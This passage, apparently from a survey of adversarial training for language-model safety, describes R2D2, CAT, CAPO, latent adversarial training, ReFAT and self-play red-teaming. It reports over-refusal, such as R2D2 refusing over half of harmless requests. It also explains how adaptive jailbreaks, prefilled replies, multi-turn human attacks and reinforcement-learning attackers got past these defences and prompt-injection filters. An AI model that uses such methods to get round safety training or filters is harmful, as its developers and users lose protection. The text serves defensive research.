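More likely, R2D2 had learned to recognise requests in their original wording. GCG and the human-written templates leave the request intact and add text around it. PAIR, TAP and the persuasive attack reword it, and the result often no longer looks like the requests in training. Prompts that a language model wrote in a single attempt, without feedback from the target, do not fit this pattern well. They succeeded only 7.2% of the time, perhaps because many still stated the request plainly.

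Averaged over all the attacks, R2D2 had the third-lowest attack success rate of the models tested, behind Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat. Training against GCG therefore defended better against GCG itself, but Meta's much larger manual red-teaming effort gave broader protection. These results come from attacks that already existed, and later attacks designed with R2D2 in mind are a harder test.

The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge marked out of ten. Mistral 7B Instruct, a chatbot built on the same family of base model, scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the method preserves general performance. But the two models were fine-tuned on different data, so the gap could overstate or understate how much the method reduced general performance. A fairer comparison would be with a model given the same training without the attacks.

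MT-Bench also does not measure over-refusal. Its questions are ordinary, so a model could answer them well and still refuse a harmless question such as how to kill a computer process. R2D2 would be prone to this if its only protection against over-refusal was its SFT loss on ordinary instructions, which contain few of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests that OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model may need to train against several kinds of attack to become more generally robust. MART's results support this, since training on GCG suffixes did little to protect against Ge and colleagues' readable test prompts. To combine the two methods, a language model would have to write new attacks while GCG kept searching for suffixes, and the target model would have to learn from both without refusing too many harmless requests.

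## Cheaper attacks inside training, 2024 to 2026

R2D2 reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by continuing old GCG searches, but each model update still took tens of thousands of forward passes, nearly all of them to test candidate suffixes. From 2024, several groups looked for inner attacks that avoid this search. Most of their methods alter the numbers that the model computes from the text, rather than the text itself. These numbers vary continuously, so a few gradient steps can find a strong attack. But no user can type such an attack, so the training is useful only if it also makes the model more resistant to real jailbreaks.

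### Attacks on token embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, ran the inner attack on these embeddings. Given a harmful request x, the attack adds a small change δ to its embeddings E(x), and adjusts δ step by step to make a harmful opening t more likely:

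$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log p_\theta(t \mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$$

Here α is the step size. The attack takes ten steps, and the change to each token's embedding must stay within a radius ε, which for most models was 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The attack works in nearly the same way as Mądry and colleagues' attack on pixels, except that it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer rather than away from the right one.

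The first of two training methods, CAT, updates the model with three loss terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(r \mid E(x)+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(t \mid E(x)+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(v \mid u)$$

With the attack in place, the first two terms make a fixed refusal r more likely and the harmful opening less likely. The third term is the loss R2D2 uses to train the model to give good answers to ordinary instructions, which outnumber the harmful requests seven to one.

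The second term has no lower limit, like the objective that made Jain and colleagues' model repeat single words. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate, and that the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set cut-offs beyond which the first two terms have almost no further effect. They also tried R2D2's away loss, which fades out without a cut-off, but found no setting that made the model both robust and useful. This is some evidence that the away loss was not what kept R2D2 usable.

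The second method, CAPO, needs no harmless examples. It compares the attacked model with the original one, whose weights are θ₀:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \left(\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(r \mid E(x))} \;-\; \log\frac{p_\theta(t \mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(t \mid E(x))} \;-\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

The loss is zero when the two logarithms differ by 1/(2β), which gives a target of 2 when β is 0.25. The attacked model should then favour the refusal over the harmful opening about seven times as strongly (e² ≈ 7.4) as the original model did without an attack. The loss rises again beyond that target, so training does not keep pushing the model towards refusal.

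### Counting the passes

Xhonneux and colleagues' appendix works out the cost of R2D2 in forward and backward passes. Suppose each update uses b_u ordinary examples and b_a harmful ones, and GCG tests B candidates in each of I steps. The number of forward passes per update is

$$F = b_u + 2b_a + b_a\,(B+1)\,I$$

The first two terms are for the weight update, in which each harmful example counts twice because it appears in both the toward and the away loss. The last term is the search. With 224 ordinary and 32 harmful examples, 512 candidates and five steps,

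$$F = 224 + 64 + 32 \times 513 \times 5 = 82{,}368$$

Backward passes add only 448 per update, because GCG needs one gradient per step. The total over 2,000 updates is 165,632,000 passes, more than 99% of them from the search.

Each CAT attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, because there are no candidates to test. The appendix lists 54 ordinary and 8 harmful examples per update, which gives 54 + 16 + 80 = 150 forward passes and 150 backward passes. Over 780 updates, the total is 234,000 passes. CAPO runs fewer updates, but all 64 examples in each batch are harmful, and its total is higher, at 552,960.

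The claimed headline saving of at least 299 times is the figure for CAPO. On the same count, R2D2 takes about 708 times as much computation as CAT. Both figures depend on which version of R2D2 is used. The batch of 224 and 32 comes from the code that Mazeika and colleagues released, whereas their paper describes eight attacks per update. With eight attacks, the search takes 8 × 513 × 5 = 20,520 forward passes per update, or about 41 million over 2,000 updates, which is about 175 times CAT's total.

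The running times fit the smaller setting better. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one update with the larger batch on a single A100. At that rate, 2,000 updates would take about 870 A100-hours, but Mazeika and colleagues reported 128 A100-hours. CAT took 3.2 seconds per update, or about 42 minutes for the whole run, which would cost less than $2 at the earlier assumed price. CAT is fast partly because it adjusts only a small set of added weights and stores the rest of the model at low precision.

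### What CAT and CAPO did to five chatbots

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open chatbots with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked each with 40 harmful requests from Mazeika and colleagues, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of an attack success rate. In the table, MMLU is the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and "harmless" is the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. The last three columns give attack success rates in per cent.

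| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| with CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| with CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| with CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| with CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
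| with CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5 | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
| with CAT | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Zephyr | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| with CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| with R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The source labels the trained version of Zephyr CAPO in this table, but its text and list of settings identify the method as CAT. It also gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40% in the text and 60% in the table.

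CAT sharply reduced GCG's success rate on every model, although the training used no suffixes. It nearly stopped PAIR on Zephyr, but made little difference on Mistral and none on Phi-3-Mini. Training on small changes to the embeddings of the original wording may not prepare a model well for the completely different sentences that PAIR generates.

The drop in GCG's success came from the attacks used in training, not just from further fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate was only 2.5 percentage points lower than on the original model. Training with one large attack step instead of ten cut GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, slightly more than the full version did, and used about a tenth of the computation per attack. The researchers tested the one-step version only on Gemma and only against GCG.

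All the trained models lost some helpfulness, with MT-Bench scores falling by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The drops were largest on Zephyr, where CAT ended up slightly below R2D2. R2D2's model also refused more than half of the harmless requests, a problem that its MT-Bench score had not shown. Xhonneux and colleagues had written these requests as commands, in the style of the harmful requests in the training data. The model refused "Tell me a story" but responded when asked politely. It had apparently learned to refuse a style of sentence, so polite phrasing could also get a harmful request answered.

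CAT also had this problem, but to a lesser degree. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the hidden markers that format a model's input as a conversation, so a model that refuses too much in conversation can still score well. With the template on, R2D2's model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none. On the other models, CAT caused at most 20 refusals.

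### Attacks on internal activations

After converting text into embeddings, a model passes them through a series of layers. Each layer updates a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations partway through the model. Later layers represent text more abstractly, so one small change there might correspond to many differently worded jailbreaks.

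Stephen Casper and colleagues applied the idea to language models in early 2024. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the attack in that work as untargeted, meaning it made the right answer less likely without aiming for any particular harmful one. In some cases the training helped a model forget secret triggers planted by poisoning its data.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, including Casper, made the attack targeted in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). Each training example had a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. They used projected gradient descent to change the model's activations so that the harmful reply became more likely and the refusal less likely, then trained the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful reply. They attacked only the activations for the request's tokens, because changing those for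 the reply could have interfered with the text the model was supposed to learn.

In the main experiments, the attack changed the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 simultaneously, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer. To keep Llama 3 helpful, the researchers penalised it when its predictions on ordinary conversations differed from the original model's.

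Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3 8B on the same kind of refusal data without any attack. The original test of R2D2 did not include this comparison. All figures in the table are percentages, and those from the third row down are attack success rates.

| | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
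| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Request alone | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. Refusal training without any attacks produced most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling, but PAIR became more successful after it. Adding the attacks to training helped most against PAIR. The model still answered nearly all of the harmless requests, which resembled the harmful ones in style and so tested over-refusal better than ordinary questions would have.

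On Llama 2 7B Chat, the latent method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. Measured by the number of passes through the model, R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computing as refusal training alone, and the latent method took nine times as much. R2D2 therefore took more than 700 times as much computing as the latent method by this count, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. The pass count doesn't reflect that a GPU can test many suffixes in parallel but has to run gradient steps one after another. Each training run lasted less than 12 hours, R2D2 on eight GPUs and the others on one. R2D2 therefore took under 96 GPU-hours, and the latent method, at about 1/36 of that, took under three.

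Untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against several attacks and much worse against others. The researchers also tried to combine latent attacks with R2D2, but training became unstable. In manual tests, they still found ways to jailbreak the Llama 3 model.

### Why the robustness might carry over to text

The min-max formula does not guarantee robustness to changes in text here, because the permitted set 𝒮 contains only small changes to the embeddings or activations of a fixed request. Replacing a token usually changes its embedding by more than 5% or 10%, and a GCG suffix adds tokens that were not in the request attacked during training.

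Every text attack has to work through the model's activations, so if different jailbreaks change the activations in a similar way, training against that change could protect against all of them. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of such a shared change. It built on work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who had proposed that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses.

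To find this direction at a given layer, Yu and colleagues took the average activation h over 500 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 500 harmless ones. They measured h at the last token of the user's message, where the model is about to begin its reply:

$$d = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}} h \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}} h$$

They then ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written templates on three models. For each jailbreak that worked, they compared the activations with those for the same request without the attack. At all but the earliest layers, all four attacks moved the activations in roughly the opposite direction to d, towards the values typical of harmless requests.

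To test whether the similarity was just a side effect, they reran the successful jailbreaks, resetting only the activations along d to their average for plain harmful requests. This stopped nearly all the attacks without making the models' writing worse. Gibberish suffixes and fluent rewordings therefore seem to depend on the same internal change, at least in models that have not been trained against it.

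ReFAT, the training method that follows from this result, has no search at all. While the model processes a harmful request, the method overwrites its activations along d:

$$h' = h - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}h + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\big(\hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}h\big)$$

Here d̂ is d scaled to length one. The second term removes the part of h that lies along d, and the third puts in the average value for harmless requests. The request now looks harmless along this direction, but the loss still trains the model to refuse it, using other evidence. Since d shifts as the weights change, it is re-estimated for each batch from a random sample of harmful and harmless requests. The method adds a few forward passes per batch.

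Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT made three models much more robust to a range of attacks, using far less computation than earlier adversarial training and preserving abilities such as question answering. In the min-max formula, ReFAT replaces the search for the worst change with a fixed guess at it. The guess may become less accurate once the model learns to rely on other features, which an attacker could then target.

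Xhonneux and colleagues have more direct evidence of transfer. Across several versions of Gemma, loss under the embedding attack had a correlation of 0.99 with loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a standard test would produce with just four models, so the correlation is weak evidence about other chatbots. They also confirmed that an embedding attack with no size limit broke every model they trained. An attacker with the weights of an open model could run that attack without having to find a text prompt that works.

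### A smaller model for the attack

Embedding and latent attacks need less computing than GCG, but still a substantial amount. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026), He, Lin and colleagues estimate that an eight-step inner attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computing in latent adversarial training. They tried to reduce the computing needed for both the attack and the weight updates. They tested only classifiers built from language models, for example to label film reviews as positive or negative.

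He and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the attack by running it on a smaller copy of the model, called a surrogate, and applying the resulting change to the full model's activations. The surrogate lacks a quarter of the neurons in the blocks that hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters. To choose which neurons to drop, they scored each one by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then adding up the absolute values over a sample of inputs. A neuron scores highly if it is active and able to affect the loss.

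The choice of which neurons to drop made a large difference. On a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, GCG succeeded 26% of the time after training with attacks generated on the full model. Generating the attacks on the surrogate instead raised the rate to 33% and cut computing by about a fifth. When the same number of neurons was dropped at random, the rate was 95%, almost as bad as with no defence, because attacks on the surrogate no longer worked on the full model. Dropping half of the neurons by score resulted in a rate of 89%.

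To make the weight updates cheaper, they froze the model and trained only a small correction to the activations at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

R has 64 rows, which pick out 64 directions, and the correction replaces the part of h along them with learned values. The defence is "low-rank" because it changes h only along these directions. It trains between 0.007% and 0.02% as many parameters as the model has. The correction has to cover a stretch of tokens at the end of the input, because information from uncorrected tokens still reaches the last one in later layers. On the Pythia model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20.

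The table shows the compute per 512-token training example, in trillions of arithmetic operations, with GCG's success rate on film reviews in brackets.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (97%) | – (99%) | – (97%) |
| R2D2-style | 3,750 (58%) | 331 (35%) | 162 (19%) |
| CAT | 185 (8%) | 76 (35%) | 32 (19%) |
| Latent adversarial training | 167 (2%) | 66 (10%) | 29 (14%) |
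| Low-rank defence with surrogate | 140 (15%) | 39 (26%) | 20 (33%) |

The new method used 29.6% less computation on average than latent adversarial training, but GCG succeeded more often against all three models when they were trained with the new method. The memory savings may matter more to a small laboratory. Training the Qwen model needed 15 gigabytes of memory instead of 56 and took 13% less time per step.

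He and colleagues also report that updating the weights took less than 3% of the computing in their R2D2-style baseline, and the search for attacks took the rest. This can be checked with their compute formula, in which a weight update takes about six operations per parameter per token. For the Llama model, with 7.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens, that comes to 23 trillion operations, or 0.6% of the 3,750 trillion in the table. The shares for Qwen and Pythia are 2.9% and 2.5%.

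The search here still takes far less compute than the 85,000-to-one ratio for running a new GCG attack on every example would imply. The R2D2-style baseline follows Howe and colleagues' version, which finds 200 attacks per round with short searches and reuses them over 200 weight updates. This is also why the baseline uses only 5 to 22 times as much compute as latent training in this table, rather than hundreds of times as much.

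In one of the tests, PasswordMatch, defences trained on activations transferred poorly to text attacks. PasswordMatch is an artificial task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token suffix makes up a large part of what the model reads. GCG succeeded 92% of the time on the undefended Pythia model, 88% after latent adversarial training, 52% after the new method and 4% after training on actual GCG suffixes. Small changes to the activations may be a reasonable substitute for a suffix on a long film review, but a poor one when the suffix is nearly as long as the input. Many harmful requests to chatbots are also short, though Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that latent training can still work on them.

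The GCG attack in these tests ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates, so a longer search would probably succeed more often against all the methods. He et al. expect their computing savings to carry over to chatbots but have not tested whether the robustness does.

### Cheaper attacks that are still text

A trainer can use both text attacks and small internal changes if some text attacks differ too much from those changes. The successors to CAT listed by He and colleagues include MixAT, a 2025 method by Csaba Dékány and colleagues that combines continuous and discrete attacks. The weak results against PAIR suggest why a combination might help. A discrete attack can change a request's wording by more than any small radius allows, and a continuous attack can then explore the area around the new wording with little compute.

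A different approach keeps GCG but shortens the suffix. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, attackers needed suffixes of up to 300 tokens to break a hardened model, and searching over that many tokens takes a lot of memory and time. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that training on shorter suffixes can protect a model against longer ones. According to its main theoretical result, resisting suffixes with a length of order M requires training only on suffixes with a length of order √M, so if an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the trainer has to make it only twice as long.

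The result describes only how the required length grows, so it does not imply that training on 20-token suffixes protects against 400-token attacks. The proof also concerns a simplified model of suffix attacks and does not cover reworded requests. To test the idea on real models, the researchers trained five chatbots with GCG suffixes of various lengths and attacked them with suffixes of other lengths. Short suffixes reduce the computation in each forward pass, but training still requires running GCG.

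A language model can also write the attacks, as in Ge and colleagues' MART, which alternated rounds of attack and training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does away with separate rounds. In its method, Self-RedTeam, a single model writes a jailbreak, responds to it as the defender, and learns from both roles using a reward model's scores. The attacker therefore always faces the current defender and cannot keep exploiting a weakness that training has already removed.

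The game is zero-sum, so whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender responds safely to every adversarial input. Like the similar guarantee in the min-max formula, this one may not hold in practice, because nothing ensures that training a real language model reaches an equilibrium. The guarantee is also limited by the reward model, since "safe" means whatever that model scores as safe.

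Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They report that its attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by sentence similarity, and that the largest safety improvement across 14 benchmarks was 95%.

Writing a 200-token attack takes about 200 forward passes, compared with 2,565 for the five GCG steps that R2D2 runs on each suffix. Self-play also needs passes to write the defender's reply, score it and update the model, so the total saving is smaller than this comparison suggests. A model that attacks itself in readable sentences may never produce the gibberish that GCG finds, so the defender would not be trained to refuse it.

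## How adversarially trained models fare against new attacks

In March 2024, Kim and colleagues posed the Purple Problem, which is to train a chatbot never to output the word "purple". They trained three chatbots to do this, using adversarial training among other methods, and then made all three output the word by rerunning the same attack on the finished models.

An attacker can also switch to a different automatic attack, or have skilled people try to jailbreak the model over several turns of conversation. Other researchers have tried both on chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, including R2D2 and a version of Llama 3 with latent adversarial training.

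### A rule with no grey areas

A defence against jailbreaks can fail because the developer's definition of harmful output allows something the model should refuse, or because the model does not follow a good definition. An attack's success rate on real harmful requests combines both kinds of failure, along with any mistakes by the judge. When the rule is simply never to write the word "purple", a text search can determine whether an answer breaks it, so every failure is due to the model not following the rule.

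Kim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could stop chatbots from saying "purple". They used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour you get by mixing red and blue, and kept 285 of them for testing. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat and a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions said "purple" in 85% to 89% of their answers. After fine-tuning on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable answers, none of them said it in reply to any test question. Suffixes generated with GCG then brought the word back at least 96% of the time.

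For adversarial training, the researchers collected ten suffixes that broke the fine-tuned model, added them at random to half of the training questions, and trained further. They tested the result with ten more suffixes, also optimised on the fine-tuned model, and all three chatbots avoided the word every time. When they then ran GCG on the adversarially trained models, the word appeared in 91.3% of LLaMA's answers, 100% of Vicuna's and 92.3% of Llama 2 Chat's. The attack on Llama 2 Chat worked only when they ran the search without its chat template.

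The ten extra suffixes were new strings, but they exploited the same model as the suffixes used in training, so they tested whether the chatbots had learned to handle that batch of attacks. Only the repeated search tested how a finished model would fare against an attacker who had its weights.

This was a weak form of adversarial training. It used a single batch of ten suffixes, which is closer to patching, whereas the min-max formula requires new attacks as the weights change. The result therefore does not prove that a method like R2D2, which kept updating its attacks, would fail in the same way. In other respects, the test conditions favoured the defence. The rule was very simple, and Kim and colleagues did not require the trained chatbots to stay useful, discarding only those that had obviously broken down, for example by giving the same answer to everything.

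A filter that blocks every answer containing "purple" would solve the problem completely. No single string identifies harmful content, so a real output filter is only as good as its definition of harm. Kim and colleagues used the classifier that judges replies in HarmBench, the comparison by Mazeika and colleagues, as an output filter, and it rejected 64.3% of the answers on an ordinary reading-comprehension test.

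### More computing for the same attack

R2D2 held up much better than the Purple Problem models when researchers ran longer GCG searches on its final weights, so attacking a model throughout training can produce real resistance to that attack. One model is not enough to show how long the resistance lasts as attackers put in more effort, or how much effort the trainer needs to keep up.

Howe and colleagues measured this trade-off on their Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, mostly with classifiers. They counted an attack as successful if it made a model misclassify an input it had previously classified correctly.

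Model size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. But Qwen2.5 chatbots consistently refused more reliably under attack as they got larger. Howe and colleagues think this is because those models had received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

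More computing for the attacker raised the success rate smoothly, both against ordinary models and against adversarially trained ones. Let D be the computing spent on adversarial training and A the computing an attack needs to reach a fixed success rate, which was 2% in the main comparison. If the relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, then

$$A \;\approx\; c\,D^{k}$$

When k is 1, the success rate stays the same if attacker and defender both double their computing. On the spam task, k was below 1 for every model size, so the success rate rises when both double. If k were 0.5, for example, the defender would need a hundred times as much training to make attacks require ten times as much computing.

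The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model might eventually take more computing than defending it. Larger models were also often more robust to kinds of attack absent from their training. But the extrapolation comes from classifiers, and the largest Pythia model had about 12 billion parameters, so a defender's advantage is only a hopeful possibility for large chatbots.

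The value of k also doesn't determine whether the attacker or the defender uses more computing overall. The defender trains once, whereas the attacker has to use A, the computing for an attack on a single input, again for every answer that needs its own attack. In the Purple Problem, however, one suffix worked on nearly every question.

### Changing the attack

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked R2D2 without using gradients. They started from a hand-written prompt template with a slot for the harmful request. They could also add a suffix found by random search. The search changes a few tokens at a time and keeps a change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply compliantly.

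Their standard template had little effect on R2D2. They noticed that training had made the model refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they wrote a different template that includes an example of the behaviour they wanted. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Attack on R2D2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 6 |
| PAIR | 48 |
| TAP | 61 |
| Standard template | 8 |
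| Standard template with random search | 12 |
| Template with an example | 90 |
| Template with an example and random search | 100 |

The top three figures come from Mazeika and colleagues, who used different requests and a different judge. The rest are based on 50 requests and count only replies that GPT-4, as the judge, gave the highest possible score. Even allowing for these differences, R2D2 did very badly. A template that takes no computing to find got past it nine times out of ten, although its training took 128 A100-hours.

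The winning template was less effective on Llama 2 Chat. Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke that model by using a suffix that worked on an easy request as the starting point for harder ones, but this method had no effect on R2D2. No single method worked well on every model they tried. The attackers had an advantage because they chose methods based on how each model behaved, which a fixed set of attacks cannot do.

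Random search also took less computation than GCG. It needs one forward pass per candidate and ran for at most 10,000 steps before a restart, and one run was usually enough. A full GCG attack takes 256,500 passes.

Claude 2 complied with only 2.1% of requests when Zou and colleagues tried suffixes found on other models in 2023. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested Claude 2.0 and got it to comply with all 50 of their requests, allowing several tries for each. One method combined their template with a suffix optimised on GPT-4. Another used Anthropic's API, which lets users write the start of Claude's reply. The low figure in 2023 therefore reflected the attacks available more than any general robustness. These results are weak evidence about how Anthropic trained the model, since R2D2 had certainly undergone adversarial training and also complied with every request.

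In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested a wider range of defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They studied twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates close to zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. Against most of the twelve, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

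Three of these defences train the model on examples of attacks:

- Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests. The attacker was a language model that proposed prompts, received a score for each and learned from the scores by reinforcement learning.
- StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case that the researchers tried with the same kind of attacker.
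- MetaSecAlign, also a defence against prompt injection, had a success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. A search in which a language model kept modifying the most promising attempts raised this to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early work on images, where training against fixed or weak attacks also stopped working when attackers adapted. They write that training has produced meaningful robustness only when attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and only against the kind of attack used there. R2D2 was not among the twelve, but it fits this description closely. It resists GCG suffixes but does badly against a prompt with a different structure.

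Data Sentinel, another of the twelve, is a prompt injection filter that comes closer to the min-max approach. A language model has to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and if it fails, the filter flags the text as containing hidden instructions. The developers fine-tuned this model with a min-max objective to detect adaptive attacks, and in their tests it detected almost all of them, including those built with GCG.

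Nasr and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning attacker to get text past the filter and make a second model do the wrong task. For example, the model might sort messages into spam and normal when the user had asked whether their tone was positive. The second model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. One successful text redefined the user's task, so it contained little that looked like a hostile instruction. Min-max training did not help here, presumably because the inner attack had never produced anything similar.

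Gradient-based attacks such as GCG were not the strongest in this study. Nasr and colleagues think they are still unreliable for text and generally recommend methods that work directly with words. This unreliability matters less for CAT and latent adversarial training, which use gradients to change embeddings and activations, not tokens.

### Skilled people over several turns

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues tested latent adversarial training against people who break chatbots professionally. The testers worked with the data company Scale AI, and most had already examined at least three leading language models before their release. They used only a chat window, with no access to weights or probabilities, and could not write any part of the model's reply.

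The team tested four defences, all applied to Llama 3 8B, on 240 requests from HarmBench. They left out defences optimised against one particular attack, which excluded R2D2. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A successful jailbreak had to pass review by a human and then by GPT-4o.

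The researchers compared people with six automatic attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, and counted the automatic attacks as successful on a request if any of the six worked. Against the three defences with public weights, one of which was latent adversarial training, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of the six attacks. Against the fourth, a closed model called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried.

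Successful jailbreaks of the latently trained model took 17.3 minutes on average, compared with 12.6 to 16.5 minutes for the other three models. This is weak evidence that latent training made the model harder to jailbreak, because the averages leave out failed attempts and the time limit cut off the slowest ones. Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between the time taken and the success rate.

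The comparison favours the human testers in some ways. They could hold a conversation with the model, whereas each automatic attack could send only one message and ran with default settings. More than one tester could try the same request, and testers could change how random the model's replies were. But two of the automatic attacks used the model's weights, which no tester could see.

About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. Some of the testers' tactics need several turns, such as approaching a harmful topic through a series of innocent-looking questions. Li and colleagues did not test people limited to one message, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between human and automatic attacks was due to human skill and how much to the extra turns. An automatic attack that can hold a conversation might close some of the gap.

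The inner attack in latent adversarial training changes the activations for a single harmful request. The model faces a different problem in a conversation where no single message is clearly harmful. Training could cover such conversations if the inner attack produced them, but they are longer, and the trainer would have to decide when the model should refuse.

Nasr and colleagues also recruited human attackers through an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and scenarios that both tried, the automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants succeeded in all of them. A case counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the participants' result is little guide to how hard the task is for one person. It is still relevant to a popular chatbot, which faces a far larger crowd than the competition drew.

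### The newest commercial models

Most models in these tests are small or several years old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker was an open language model with its refusals removed, running on local processors. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that it was. The table gives the success rate in per cent.

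| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| PAIR (partial runs) | 7.7 | 4.7 | – |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.2 | 0.04 | – |

These rates are far lower than the 60.8% that TAP reached on R2D2, although the requests and judges differ too much for a close comparison. The results do not show that adversarial training caused the lower rates, because Franco treated the models as black boxes and had no versions trained with and without it to compare. Better data, larger models or ordinary safety training could explain the rates equally well.

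The rates are also lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve, because TAP searched only three levels deep, nobody designed an attack for these models, and no human experts took part. In the tests of R2D2 and the twelve defences, attacks designed for the target raised success rates from low to high.

As with R2D2, though, disguises that have been public for years hardly ever work, while attacks that reword the request still do. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in the first of its three rounds, so it did not need a long search.

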